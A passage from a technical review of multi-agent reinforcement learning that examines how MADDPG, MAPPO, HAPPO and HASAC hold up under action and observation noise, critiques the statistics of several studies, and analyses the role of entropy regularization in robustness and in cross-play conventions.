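Li and colleagues found no significant difference in robustness or resilience among MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO when they averaged over all the disturbances. When they separated the disturbances by type, MADDPG did better with unreliable actions, and MAPPO and HAPPO did better with unreliable observations. They recommend choosing the algorithm by the type of disturbance, but their text does not report the size of MADDPG's advantage under action noise or a significance test for it.

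The numbers they do give concern how a team's robustness relates to its cooperative return. For each disturbance, they calculated how much return the teams lost and how strong this relationship was. Teams that cooperated well were usually also the robust ones under mild disturbances, but cooperative return predicted robustness much less well under severe ones. Across all the disturbances, severity correlated strongly with this weakening (r = 0.85).

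Under action noise alone, the correlation was weak (r = 0.37, p = 0.19). Excluding MADDPG raised r to 0.69 and made the correlation significant. MADDPG therefore does not follow the pattern of the other two algorithms, but r does not measure how much more return it earns. Judging from the r and p-values with MADDPG included, that correlation rests on only about 14 data points, despite the 82,620 evaluations.

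In the appendix, Li and colleagues attribute the low correlation largely to MADDPG's strength when a single agent is disturbed. Their explanation does not easily account for this strength, because MADDPG's exploration noise shifts every agent's action slightly at every step and so most resembles small disturbances of the whole team. It gives the agents little practice with one teammate whose actions are often completely wrong, and none with a teammate fully controlled by an adversary.

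Robustness to one type of disturbance also poorly predicted robustness to another. Li and colleagues found significantly lower correlations between observation, action and environment disturbances than within each type. The difference between single-agent and whole-team disturbances was smaller (p < 0.05 for robustness). The degrees of freedom in the test of this smaller difference match 12 × 12 = 144 entries, but 12 disturbances form only 66 distinct pairs. If the test counted pairs twice, the evidence for the difference is weaker than the reported p-value suggests.

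### What the study says about entropy

Li and colleagues do not report policy entropy, so their results do not show how far it fell in each task or whether the teams with the least random policies were the most fragile. Plotting robustness against σ for the MAPPO teams in one continuous task would be a simple first check.

According to their description of the software, MADDPG uses different action distributions for training and testing. This suggests that its exploration noise was off during the tests and that the MADDPG teams were fully deterministic when they outperformed MAPPO and HAPPO.

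Li and colleagues attribute the opposite result, under observation noise, to the centralized critic of MAPPO and HAPPO. This explanation has a more obvious problem, because MADDPG has a centralized critic too. MADDPG's critic even receives more information, since it sees the agents' actions as well as the state.

Li and colleagues trained MADDPG teams with exploration noise ranging from 0.001 to 1, which allows a fairly direct test of the claim that persistent exploration noise protects MADDPG. If noise of 0.1 makes a team robust, a team trained with 0.001 should do noticeably worse under action disturbances. The study does not separately report the effect of exploration noise under action disturbances, but its results are public, so other researchers could make this comparison without training new teams. A fair comparison would also include the teams' undisturbed returns, since a team that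 explores too little may never learn the task properly.

More exploration helped MAPPO and HAPPO (t(107) = 6.64, p < 0.001). The 107 degrees of freedom match 108 pairs of results (18 tasks × 2 algorithms × 3 outcomes), so the test appears to pool cooperation, robustness and resilience. If so, only a third of the pairs concern robustness. Action noise accounts for only six of the 13 disturbances behind each robustness score. Pairs from the same task are also unlikely to be independent, so the p-value probably overstates the strength of the evidence.

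A higher entropy bonus could produce this result without making the final policy more random, by helping the team find a better convention that raises its return with and without noise. Robustness to action noise would have to improve more than the cooperative return to support the entropy explanation.

### The regression on tuned teams

Li and colleagues also looked for the best combination of settings in each task and used a regression to estimate what each setting contributed. These are the weights for the settings most relevant here:

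| Setting | Cooperation | Robustness | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy coefficient 0.0001 | 0.34 | 0.92* | 0.14 |
| Entropy coefficient 0.001 | 2.01** | 0.62* | 0.27 |
| Entropy coefficient 0.1 | −1.10** | 1.23** | 0.12 |
| Exploration noise 0.001 | 0.74 | −0.20 | −1.16* |
| Exploration noise 0.01 | −3.20 | 0.76 | −1.40 |
| Exploration noise 0.5 | −0.71 | −0.25 | −1.73 |
| Exploration noise 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

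One asterisk means p < 0.05 and two mean p < 0.001. The defaults, an entropy coefficient of 0.01 and exploration noise of 0.1, have no weights because they are the baseline.

The results do not show that a large entropy bonus improves robustness at the expense of cooperation, because the coefficients of 0.001 and 0.0001, which are below the default, also have positive weights for robustness. If more randomness protected a team, those weights should have been negative.

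The weights are also not effects in the usual sense. Li and colleagues modelled the improvement j from a tuned combination as

j = Σᵢ wᵢhᵢ + error,

where hᵢ is the improvement from changing setting i on its own, and wᵢ is its weight. Suppose that an entropy coefficient of 0.1 improves robustness by 10% on its own in some task. A weight of 1.23 then adds 12.3% to the predicted improvement of the tuned team. If the same coefficient reduces robustness by 10% on its own, the weight subtracts 12.3%. A positive weight therefore means that a setting's separate effect tends to carry over into the combination, whether that effect is good or bad.

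The weights are a poor guide to average effects in other rows too. Leaky ReLU, a variant of the function that each unit of a neural network applies to its input, improved results on average when Li and colleagues changed nothing else (p < 0.001), but its weight across all outcomes is negative (−0.24).

No exploration-noise setting has a significant weight for robustness, so the regression doesn't support the idea that this noise protects a team. It isn't strong evidence against the idea either, because robustness here again combines all 13 disturbances. The zeros for noise of 1 presumably mean that no task's best combination included it. Targets of 5 or 25 rewards also have no significant weights for robustness, but like the default of 20, they leave most of the later actions noisy.

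### Early stopping

Early stopping here means keeping the best version of a team from any point in training instead of the last one. On average, it improved robustness by 13.62%, cooperation by 2.85% and resilience by 2.48%. Li and colleagues observed that robustness can keep changing after the cooperative return has levelled off. This would follow if a team first learned its task and then became fragile as it lost its remaining entropy.

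However, the chosen version was the one with the highest sum of cooperation, robustness and resilience, so part of the gain comes from the selection itself. If a score only varies at random between ten saved versions, the best of them is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and that gain would disappear in a new set of test episodes.

Selection can also explain why robustness gained the most. If the three scores fluctuate independently around constant levels, picking the highest sum raises each score in proportion to its variance. Robustness gained 4.8 times as much as cooperation, which selection alone would produce if the standard deviation of robustness were about 2.2 times that of cooperation. Scores under disturbance probably fluctuate more, since they include the randomness of the disturbance.

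Part of the gain could still be real, which researchers could test by selecting versions on one set of disturbed episodes and scoring them on another. Evidence for the entropy explanation would need more detail than the averages Li and colleagues report, which combine all the algorithms and disturbances. It would have to show that the best MAPPO versions came from before the fall in entropy and that early stopping helped MAPPO more than MADDPG under action noise.

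### Other differences between the algorithms

The three algorithms shared many settings, including the size of their networks, their learning rates and their discount factor. They still differed in much more than exploration noise:

| Feature | MAPPO and HAPPO | MADDPG |
|---|---|---|
| Actor's output | A probability distribution | One action, squeezed into a fixed range |
| Critic's input | State | State and all agents' actions |
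| Return estimates | Generalized advantage estimation | Targets with 20 rewards |
| Rescaling of the critic's targets | PopArt | None listed |
| Training data | Latest batch, used five times | Samples of 1,000 from a buffer of 5,000 |
| Limit on each policy change | Clipping at 0.05 (MAPPO) or 0.1 (HAPPO) | None listed |
| Noise late in training | Whatever the policy retains | Standard deviation of 0.1 |

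Two of these settings, generalized advantage estimation (GAE) and PopArt, probably put the PPO methods at a disadvantage. GAE blends short-term and long-term estimates of how good an action was, and PopArt rescales the critic's targets as returns grow. Both were on by default, but Li and colleagues found that both lowered cooperation, robustness and resilience in their tasks.

Such settings can have a large effect. In a separate test on a simulated running robot with six agents, MAPPO's return was 19,273 with its default settings, 6,629 without GAE and 8,876 without PopArt. In a simple navigation task, switching off GAE changed the return only from −27.6 to −26.1. A ranking of MAPPO and MADDPG can therefore depend on the settings chosen for each.

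Poor settings cannot explain the whole pattern, though. If MADDPG had just learned the tasks better, it should also have done better under observation noise, but it did worse. A convincing explanation must include something that matters specifically under action noise.

MADDPG's critic is one possible explanation. If it is too coarse to represent narrow peaks in value, as discussed earlier, the actors will tend to choose actions where small errors reduce the return only slightly. This could happen even with very little exploration noise.

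The typical size of the actions could also matter. With uniform replacement noise, the average squared deviation is four times as large for an action at the limit of the range as for one in the middle, so the same noise disturbs an algorithm less if it learns smaller actions.

The greedy disturbance probably also differs between the algorithms. If MADDPG's critic chooses the replacement action, the harm depends on how accurate the critic is, and it has little data on actions far from the ones the team usually takes. For a Gaussian MAPPO policy, the least likely action is always at the end of the range farthest from the intended one. That is a large error at every disturbed step, though not always the most harmful one. Random replacement does not depend on the algorithm, so it would give the fairest comparison.

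### The effects of other hyperparameters

In nine of the 18 tasks, changing one hyperparameter affected the results more than changing the algorithm. Li and colleagues found that the critic usually worked best with a higher learning rate than the actor. They attribute this to stability, because the critic can then keep up with a slowly changing policy. Sharing one network among all agents reduced performance on average but helped in the traffic tasks, where the agents have similar jobs. Lower discount factors, combined with other changes, helped in tasks with short episodes.

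The best settings for each task improved cooperation by 53%, robustness by 35% and resilience by 60%. They also improved teams that trained with ERNIE, a method designed to make agents robust. Choosing the best of many results inflates these gains somewhat, as it does with early stopping.

The percentages need care for another reason. Li and colleagues measured each change relative to the progress that the default team had made over an untrained one:

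(R_new − R_default) / (R_default − R_untrained).

Suppose an untrained team earns 10, and improvement is measured relative to the default team's lead over it. If the default team earns 100 and a new setting raises this to 108, the improvement is 8/90, or 9%. If the default team earns only 12 under a severe disturbance and the new setting raises this to 20, the same 8-point gain is 8/2, or 400%. Small denominators like this are a likely reason that some single settings changed robustness by more than 1,000%. Li and colleagues limited the influence of extreme values before averaging, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

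### QMIX and MAPPO with a traitor

An earlier comparison gave a less clear result. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested MAPPO and the off-policy QMIX in two StarCraft II battles. Guo and colleagues took control of one agent and trained it as a "traitor" that tried to make its own team lose, while the policies of the other agents stayed fixed. They measured each result over 32 battles:

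| Battle | Algorithm | Wins without traitor | Wins with traitor | Team reward with traitor | Enemies killed with traitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five mixed units a side | QMIX | 97% | 0% | 10.07 | 1.34 |
| Five mixed units a side | MAPPO | 100% | 0% | 11.59 | 2.13 |
| Eleven marines a side | QMIX | 100% | 6% | 9.88 | 4.81 |
| Eleven marines a side | MAPPO | 100% | 0% | 10.53 | 6.31 |

QMIX's 6% win rate, which Guo and colleagues took as a sign that it was more robust to disturbed actions, is only two wins in 32 battles. If MAPPO had the same chance of winning, it would still lose all 32 about 13% of the time. MAPPO did better on team reward and killed more enemies in both battle scenarios. Team reward is closer to the definition of robustness that Li and colleagues later used.

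The experiment is stronger evidence about how teams fail than about which algorithm is better. Ten marines without a traitor could beat eleven enemies almost every time, so losing one fighter does not explain the defeats. The traitor hid behind its teammates, and its behaviour affected their decisions. A team may cope with occasional random actions but still fail when a teammate misleads it throughout the battle, so these results do not show how the algorithms rank under ordinary action noise.

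The difference under disturbed observations was much larger. With small adversarial changes to what the agents saw, MAPPO won 66% of the five-unit battles and 31% of the eleven-marine battles, compared with 9% and 0% for QMIX. This agrees with the later finding that MAPPO handles observation noise better than MADDPG. Guo and colleagues suggested that the centralized network used in training might explain MAPPO's advantage, and Li and colleagues later suggested much the same, but QMIX also trains with such a network.

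### PPO and SAC on a cart-pole

Experiments with one agent remove the problem of coordination, which makes them less realistic for teams but easier to interpret. The clearest result favours the on-policy method. Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022), in *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, trained controllers to balance a pole on a moving cart. They compared PPO with the off-policy method SAC and with RARL and RAP, two methods that train against adversaries. PPO and SAC trained without disturbances. Glossop and colleagues then disturbed the force that each controller applied to the cart:

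| Disturbance of the force | Result |
|---|---|
| White noise | RAP slightly ahead, but all four methods did well |
| A sudden, lasting push | PPO almost unaffected up to 5 newtons; SAC slightly better at low levels but failed sooner |
| A push lasting two steps | PPO, SAC and RARL withstood stronger pushes than RAP |
| A repeating sawtooth wave | PPO did best and SAC was especially weak |
| A repeating triangle wave | Same ranking as for the sawtooth wave |

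SAC was less robust than PPO even though it rewards randomness throughout training, which suggests that lasting randomness may not be enough to protect a policy. However, this result comes from one simple task, and Glossop and colleagues did not measure how random either policy was.

White noise had little effect. In a supplementary test, PPO's tracking error was 0.215 without noise, 0.197 with action noise at a scale of 1, and 0.264 at a scale of 3. Tapping the pole itself raised the error to about 20. Training PPO with noisy actions brought no obvious improvement.

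This is roughly what the linear-quadratic problem predicts, since a pole that stays nearly upright behaves almost linearly. A lasting push is different because it does not average out. In the earlier example, where x moves to x + u and the controller chooses u = −Kx, a constant push d moves the system's resting point to

x = d/K.

With K = 0.618, the system settles at 1.6d. A weaker controller with K = 0.3 settles at 3.3d, which may be too far for a real pole to recover. PPO and SAC could therefore perform almost equally under white noise but very differently under a lasting push, just because one corrects errors more strongly. The replacement noise that Li and colleagues used is usually closer to white noise or a series of short pushes than to a lasting push.

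### Other single-agent evidence

Training with noise appeared more useful for a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah. In *Robust Gymnasium*, Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) added Gaussian noise with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.15 to the robot's actions. PPO's performance fell quickly as the noise increased, especially when it had trained without noise. SAC's performance also fell under disturbances, but Gu and colleagues did not rank the two algorithms. They also tested disturbances in a two-agent version of the task, but only with MAPPO and IPPO, which are both on-policy.

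*Model-free reinforcement learning with noisy actions for automated experimental control in optics* (2024) trained controllers for an optical system with imprecise motors. In a simulated version of the system, the off-policy methods SAC, TD3 and TQC (a relative of SAC) learned much better than PPO, which is on-policy. But the noise was present from the start of training, so the experiment measured how well the algorithms learn with noise, not how well a finished policy copes with unfamiliar noise. Off-policy methods also reuse their data, which gives them an advantage when training is short.

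DDPG, the single-agent method on which MADDPG is based, was ahead of PPO for the first 100,000 steps but well behind the other off-policy methods. In one version of the task, PPO caught up with it after about 150,000 steps. Results for SAC or TD3 are therefore not a substitute for results for MADDPG.

Learning from other policies' data can also make an agent more fragile. Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations*, studied offline methods, which learn from a fixed dataset and never try out actions themselves. They disturbed the joints of simulated walking robots by changing each action a to

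a′ = a + δa,

with δ either random or chosen to do as much damage as possible. The offline methods were more vulnerable than methods that interact with the environment. Their robustness depended on how widely the dataset covered the possible states and actions, which fits the idea that exposure matters more than whether a method is on-policy or off-policy.

But when Ayabe and colleagues trained the offline methods on data that included disturbed actions, robustness did not improve significantly. They point out that offline methods keep a policy close to the behaviour in its dataset, so the data would need to contain actions already adapted to the disturbance. MADDPG is less restricted because its agents can try a correction and learn from the result.

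Researchers seldom test DDPG, TD3, SAC, TRPO (a predecessor of PPO) and PPO with the same environment, reward and evaluation code, according to *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026), a study of an underwater robot. Newer software such as *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) makes such comparisons easier. It includes 17 robust algorithms and standard versions of PPO, TRPO and SAC, all evaluated under 273 kinds and levels of disturbance. One of the robust methods, which varies the simulator's physics during training, runs on both PPO and SAC, so researchers could compare the two algorithms under the same robust training method.

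Chen and colleagues found that robust methods did better than standard ones on average, but both got much worse as disturbances grew stronger. The type of disturbance a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it did best. Action disturbances are not listed as the main target of any of the 17 methods.

*Action Noise in Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) already has most of the design needed to test whether persistent noise protects a policy. It measured how exploration noise affects learning and performance across 720 combinations of six environments, four algorithms (DDPG, TD3, SAC and a deterministic version of SAC), five noise scales, three noise schedules and two types of noise. Including the deterministic version of SAC makes it possible to separate the effect of added exploration noise from that of the policy's own randomness. Running the trained policies with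 exploration noise off and 10% of their actions replaced at random would show whether noise that lasts through training leaves a more robust policy than noise that fades.

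## Keeping policies random through entropy regularization

If teams become fragile because their policies lose randomness, an obvious remedy is to reward randomness more strongly through entropy regularization. This can be done with PPO's entropy bonus or with the maximum-entropy objective, which also counts future entropy as reward. Enough entropy regularization can make a policy robust to certain changes in its environment and help separately trained teams learn compatible conventions, but the theoretical guarantees are much weaker for disturbed actions.

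### Robustness to changed rewards

In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, Eysenbach and Levine (2021) trained agents to reach a goal, then added obstacles or moved the goal. An ordinary agent always used the same route, so it failed when that route stopped working. A maximum-entropy agent had learned several routes, so it could still succeed.

They also proved that the maximum-entropy objective guards against a worst-case change in rewards. The simplest case is a single choice among k actions. Suppose an adversary lowers the reward of each action a by d(a), where a negative d(a) is an increase, and that the average of exp(d(a)/β) over the k actions must not exceed 1. The lowest expected reward the adversary can force is then

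E[r] − β(ln k − H(π)).

This is the maximum-entropy objective, E[r] + βH(π), minus a constant. The policy that maximizes the objective is therefore also the best policy against this adversary.

With five actions and β = 0.1, a deterministic policy can lose 0.16, a policy that takes its favourite action 90% of the time can lose 0.11, and a uniform policy loses nothing. Against the 90% policy, the adversary's best move is to cut the favourite action's reward by 0.15 and raise the reward of each other action by 0.21. Randomness helps because the agent sometimes takes the actions whose rewards were raised.

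A larger β allows larger changes. Consistent with this, only the agent with the largest entropy coefficient withstood the larger disturbances in an experiment by Eysenbach and Levine. Adding Gaussian noise to an ordinary policy worked less well, because the noise could get the agent around a new obstacle but also pushed it into low-reward areas, where a maximum-entropy policy can act less randomly.

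Action noise changes the rewards in a different way. If noise replaces the chosen action with a uniformly random one with probability ε, the expected reward of choosing a becomes

(1−ε)r(a) + εr̂,

where r̂ is the average reward over all k actions. This lies just outside the adversary's set unless all the rewards are equal, though a slightly larger set would include it. However, the noise shrinks every difference in reward by the same factor, so the best action is still the best. An agent that randomizes over several actions gains nothing from it, because the noise has not spoiled its favourite any more than the alternatives.

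### Disturbed transitions and actions

Over several steps, a replaced action works like a change in the environment's transition probabilities. Eysenbach and Levine have a second theorem for such changes, which Liu and colleagues extended to teams in a later version of their work on HASAC. Let p be the original transition probabilities and p̃ the disturbed ones. The theorem covers every p̃ that satisfies

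E[Σₜ ln ∬ p(s′|s,a′)/p̃(s′|s,a′) da′ ds′] ≤ c

for some constant c. For an episode of T steps, it guarantees that

lowest return ≥ exp(J_MaxEnt + ln T),

where J_MaxEnt is the maximum-entropy objective for the undisturbed task with a transformed reward. The transformation takes the logarithm of the original reward, so rewards must be positive. The transitions must also have finite entropy. That excludes simulated robots with continuous states and fully deterministic physics, because their transitions have an entropy of minus infinity.

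HASAC itself trains on the ordinary reward, so the policy it finds doesn't maximize this lower bound.

Replacement noise is compatible with the ratio in the theorem because an agent's intended action still goes through with probability 1−ε, so p̃ is at least (1−ε)p and the ratio is at most 1/(1−ε). But bounds of this kind become very weak in long episodes. For N agents with positive rewards over T steps, the same reasoning guarantees only a fraction (1−ε)^(NT) of a baseline return, which is the probability that noise never replaces an action. For two robot hands over 80 steps with ε = 0.1, that fraction is about one in 21 million. A team could do far better, but only by recovering from disturbances, which the bound doesn't account for.

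Liu and colleagues also state a theorem about disturbed actions directly. It assumes that every agent gives every action a nonzero probability, and it limits the disturbance by

E[Σₜ ln ∫ π(a′|s)/π(ā′|s) da′] ≤ c,

where ā is the disturbed action. Roughly, the executed action must not be much less likely under the team's own policy than the intended one. For one agent with five actions, replacing a 90% favourite by a 2.5% alternative gives a log ratio of 3.6. If the favourite has a probability of 99.9% and the alternative 0.025%, the log ratio is 8.3. For a Gaussian policy, a shift of 0.5 from the mean gives 1.4 when σ is 0.3 and 12.5 when σ is 0.1.

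This theorem is the closest thing to a formal link between low entropy and fragility, since it covers fewer disturbances as a policy becomes more deterministic. But it proves only that some positive c exists, not that c is large enough to cover 10% replacement noise. The greedy disturbance that Li and colleagues probably applied to MAPPO picks the least likely action, which is the hardest one to fit inside the set of disturbances the theorem covers. The theorem also does not apply to MADDPG's deterministic actors, although MADDPG was the more robust method in their study.

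### How HASAC works

HASAC stands for heterogeneous-agent soft actor-critic. It is an off-policy method, like MADDPG, but its actors output probability distributions. The team maximizes

E[Σₜ (rₜ + β Σᵢ H(πᵢ(·|oᵢ)))],

which adds the entropy of every agent to the shared reward. A training update has four parts:

1. The algorithm draws stored experience from a replay buffer and samples the next joint action a′ from the current policies.
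2. It trains two critics on the target y = r + γ[Q′(s′, a′) − β Σᵢ ln πᵢ(a′ᵢ|o′ᵢ)], where Q′ is the lower of the two critics' estimates. On average, the last term adds future entropy.
3. It updates the agents one after another in random order. Each agent maximizes the average of Q − β ln πᵢ, using the new policies of teammates that have already moved and the old policies of the rest.
4. If automatic temperature is on, it raises β when entropy is below a target and lowers β when entropy is above it.

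HAPPO also updates its agents in sequence, but it reweights old data by a product of probability ratios. Le and Ta found that this product could become extremely noisy. HASAC avoids it by sampling new actions for the updated teammates and estimating their value with the critic.

Updating the agents in sequence seems to help. Liu and colleagues tested HASAC against a version that updates all agents at once, using nine tasks with two robot hands. HASAC had the higher average return in every task, but its lead ranged from 26% in a catching task to 1% in closing a door.

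### Quantal response equilibrium

With exact calculations and finitely many actions, HASAC's updates never lower the maximum-entropy objective, and they converge to a quantal response equilibrium. This is a version of Nash equilibrium in which players choose better actions more often instead of always choosing the best one. Each agent's policy satisfies

πᵢ(a) ∝ exp(Qᵢ(a)/β),

where Qᵢ(a) is the expected value of action a given how the teammates behave, including their randomness. As β approaches zero, the agents approach ordinary best responses.

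There can be several such equilibria, and HASAC doesn't always find the best one. In the earlier game with payoffs of 5, 10 and 20 for matching on A, B and C, both agents begin at 60% A, 20% B and 20% C. With β = 10, the first agent moves to 53% A, 21% B and 26% C, and the second responds with 44%, 22% and 34%. The second agent still plays A most often, but it now plays C often enough to make C the first agent's best choice in the next round, and the team moves to C. With β = 5, the first agent puts 71% on A straight away, and the team stays on A.

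Liu and colleagues calculated where the policies end up. The returns below follow from their probabilities. "Greedified" means that each agent always takes its most probable action, and the noise replaces each agent's action with a uniformly random one 10% of the time:

| β | Final probabilities of A, B, C | Sampled: no noise | Sampled: noise | Greedified: no noise | Greedified: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
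| 1 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 5.0 | 1.9 | 5 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 98.5%, 0.8%, 0.8% | 4.3 | 1.3 | 5 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 2.2%, 2.2%, 95.6% | 16.5 | 12.1 | 20 | 14.9 |
| 15 | 12.8%, 13.5%, 73.7% | 2.7 | 0.7 | 20 | 14.9 |
| 20 | 25.1%, 27.9%, 47.0% | −7.3 | −7.6 | 20 | 14.9 |

Entropy regularization raises the team's return under noise from 1.9 to 14.9 because it leads the team to a better convention. Once the team has learned that convention, keeping the randomness only lowers the return. At β = 20, the sampled team loses just 0.3 to the noise, the smallest loss in the table, because its own randomness has already ruined its coordination.

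### Fixed Gaussian noise as an alternative

An experiment by Liu and colleagues bears on whether persistent exploration noise can replace entropy regularization. They compared HASAC with a version that used deterministic policies, added fixed Gaussian noise for exploration and had no entropy term in its objective. On a simulated four-legged robot with one agent for each leg, HASAC reached a higher return, while the deterministic version's results varied widely between runs.

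Fixed noise was therefore less useful for learning than HASAC's adjustable randomness. But the test measured returns without disturbances, so it doesn't show which version would perform better under action noise. The two versions also differed in both their actors and their objective, and either difference could explain the gap.

HASAC's lead over on-policy methods has a similar problem. It did best in 34 of Liu and colleagues' 38 tasks, compared with methods that included MAPPO and HAPPO. On the four-legged robot, however, MAPPO and HAPPO had an entropy coefficient of 0, while HASAC used a weight of 0.2. A fair test of the maximum-entropy objective would give MAPPO a substantial entropy bonus too.

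### Pursuit with disturbed robots

The same researchers tested robustness in a pursuit game where teams of two, four or six robots chase a faster evader. They compared HASAC with MAPPO, HAPPO and HATD3, a version of MATD3 that updates the agents in sequence.

For the action test, Liu and colleagues took over one robot and trained it to minimize the team's reward while the other policies stayed fixed. HASAC did best and MAPPO came second, ahead of HATD3. In ten trials with six wheeled robots in a five-metre-square arena, HASAC's lead over the other methods was statistically significant (p < 0.05).

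MAPPO's second place doesn't fit well with the explanation by Li and colleagues, who found that MADDPG was particularly strong when a single agent was disturbed. HATD3 has persistent noise in both its data and its targets, so it should have had an even better chance of learning cautious behaviour. But this result is weak evidence, because HATD3 was still struggling to converge after 20 million training steps and may simply have been worse at the task. The attacks also barely changed any method's performance, which Liu and colleagues took as a sign that the game is naturally robust to disturbed actions.

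A second test moved every robot by a small random amount after each action. This simulates noisy motors better than a hostile robot does, and it also resembles Gaussian exploration noise. In trials with real robots on artificial grass and other surfaces, MAPPO and HAPPO teams drifted into unfamiliar situations and let the evader escape. HATD3 teams were less affected, which Liu and colleagues attributed to the exploration noise in those teams' training data, but they surrounded the evader only loosely and it still got away. HASAC teams cornered and caught it.

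Both results fit the earlier point that Gaussian exploration noise gives a team practice with small errors, but not with a hostile teammate.

### One joint policy from any start

Entropy regularization can also determine which convention a team learns. Forkel and colleagues proved that, for every Dec-POMDP, training with an entropy coefficient above some finite threshold reaches the same joint policy from any starting point, and that this policy respects all the symmetries of the task. A symmetry is a relabelling of states, observations and actions that leaves the task unchanged, such as swapping two equally good signals.

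The theorem assumes a separate logit for every action after every history, exact gradients and infinitely small steps. An earlier version of the paper also claimed convergence with noisy gradients and ordinary step sizes. Forkel and colleagues withdrew that claim after finding a mistake in its proof, but they still expect it to be true.

The threshold is easy to calculate in their game from the earlier discussion of conventions. Matching on action 1 or on action 2 earns 2, combining action 1 with action 2 loses 2, and action 3 always earns 1. Suppose both agents choose action 1 with probability q + x and action 2 with probability q − x, where x is a slight preference for the first convention. Action 1 is then worth 8x more than action 2. An agent that responds with the softmax rule ends up with a preference of about

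4qx/β.

If β is greater than 4q, the preference shrinks and both conventions stay equally likely. Otherwise it grows until the team settles on one of them. The balanced policy satisfies q/(1−2q) = exp(−2q/β), so the threshold is at q = 0.27 and β = 1.10. This agrees with the experiments by Forkel and colleagues, which placed the threshold β between 1.0 and 1.2. At the threshold, each agent chooses the cautious action 3 about 45% of the time, but greedification makes it choose action 3 every time.

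The result holds for an entropy bonus like PPO's but not for the maximum-entropy objective that HASAC uses. Forkel and colleagues show this by adding a second round to the game that takes place only if the agents earn a reward of 2 in the first. In that round, each agent chooses among ten actions, none of which gives any reward. If both choose at random, they add 2 ln 10, or 4.6 nats, of entropy. Choosing at random in the first round gives only 3.2 nats in total, since the agents often miss the second round. Under the maximum-entropy objective, a higher β therefore strengthens the incentive to settle on one convention.

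### Hanabi, Overcooked and Yokai

Forkel and colleagues tested their prediction with IPPO in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other limited hints. The maximum score is 25. Self-play measures how well a team does with the partners it trained with. Cross-play mixes players from separately trained teams. All the scores below are for greedified policies:

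| Players | Self-play, coefficient 0.01 | Cross-play, coefficient 0.01 | Self-play, higher coefficient | Cross-play, higher coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

The higher coefficient was 0.05 for two to four players and 0.08 for five. With two players, raising the coefficient lowered the self-play score by 0.03 points and increased the cross-play score by 9. The cross-play score of 24.45 beat the previous record of 24.30, set by an algorithm designed for cross-play. Each setting had only four or five training runs, but the gaps at the lower coefficient are far too large to be due to chance. Forkel and colleagues chose 0.05 based on earlier results and then trained new two-player teams for the final scores, so the selection did not inflate them.

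Networks without memory, which saw only the latest observation, needed much higher coefficients before their players became compatible. Forkel and colleagues suggest that these players must squeeze information into very specialized conventions because they cannot remember earlier hints.

In Overcooked, cross-play between greedified policies sometimes kept improving up to an entropy coefficient of 0.50, five times the largest value in the study by Li and colleagues. Without greedification, returns fell at high coefficients because the players kept making random moves.

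The method failed in Yokai, another cooperative card game. Cross-play scores matched self-play scores only when the entropy coefficient was so high that the teams could no longer learn to play well, and greedification did not fix this.

### Unfamiliar partners and random noise

Cross-play is a different test from action noise. An unfamiliar partner may follow another convention throughout the game, while random noise occasionally interrupts a partner whose convention is familiar. The three-action game shows how much this matters:

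| Team | Self-play | Average cross-play | 10% random replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always action 1, or always action 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.69 |
| Always action 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

The average cross-play score assumes that half of the teams use each convention. Strong entropy regularization followed by greedification leads to action 3, which is better with strangers but worse under this noise. The Hanabi results therefore do not show that high-entropy training makes a team robust to disturbed actions, and Forkel and colleagues did not test that.

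It might do so in other tasks. A convention that depends on one exact signal could fail under both tests. One could check whether the two kinds of robustness are correlated by replacing 10% of the greedified Hanabi teams' moves with random legal ones.

### Tasks that require precision

The main objection to strong entropy regularization is that some tasks reward only precise behaviour. An agent whose teammates act randomly may learn to avoid a plan that would work if everyone followed it.

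Forkel and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which Alice sees either a cat or a dog. She can send Bob an "on" or "off" signal, reveal the animal for a penalty, or end the game for a reward of 1. Bob earns 10 for naming the animal correctly, loses 10 for naming it wrongly, and earns 1 for opting out. Using a private code, such as "on" for cat, earns 10 but fails with a partner who uses the opposite code. The best policy that works with any similarly trained partner is to reveal the animal, which earns 7 if the penalty is 3.

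With a suitable coefficient, training finds this policy. When revealing the animal reduces the reward by 8, the policy should still earn 2, more than the 1 for ending the game, but training above the entropy threshold no longer finds it because Bob acts too randomly. At β = 8.1, a Bob who knows the answer gives it only 71% of the time, names the wrong animal 6% of the time and otherwise opts out. His expected reward is 6.7, so revealing the animal gives the team −1.3, and Alice learns to end the game. Greedification can't correct her choice, because she learned it with an unreliable partner. Revealing would earn more than ending the game only at a β below about 4, but Forkel and colleagues found that with low entropy the players settle on a private code.

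In continuous tasks, the effect of entropy regularization depends on the width of a peak in value. Near a peak with curvature |Q″|, the maximum-entropy objective equals the height of the peak minus (β/2) ln |Q″|, plus terms that are the same for all peaks. In the earlier example, one peak had a height of 10 and a curvature of 100, and the other had a height of 9 and a curvature of 1. The flat peak wins if

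(β/2) ln 100 > 1,

or β > 0.43. The flat peak is also the better place for a greedified policy under action noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, so entropy regularization can protect a team even if the team is deterministic when it runs.

Entropy regularization needs a large β to move the policy to the flat peak. At the common value of 0.01, the policy stays on the sharp peak and becomes more precise. Fixed training noise with a standard deviation of about 0.14 is enough to make the flat peak better, because the agent cannot reduce that noise. If the task has no noise at execution, or if the flat option fails to complete the task, a high β only lowers the team's performance.

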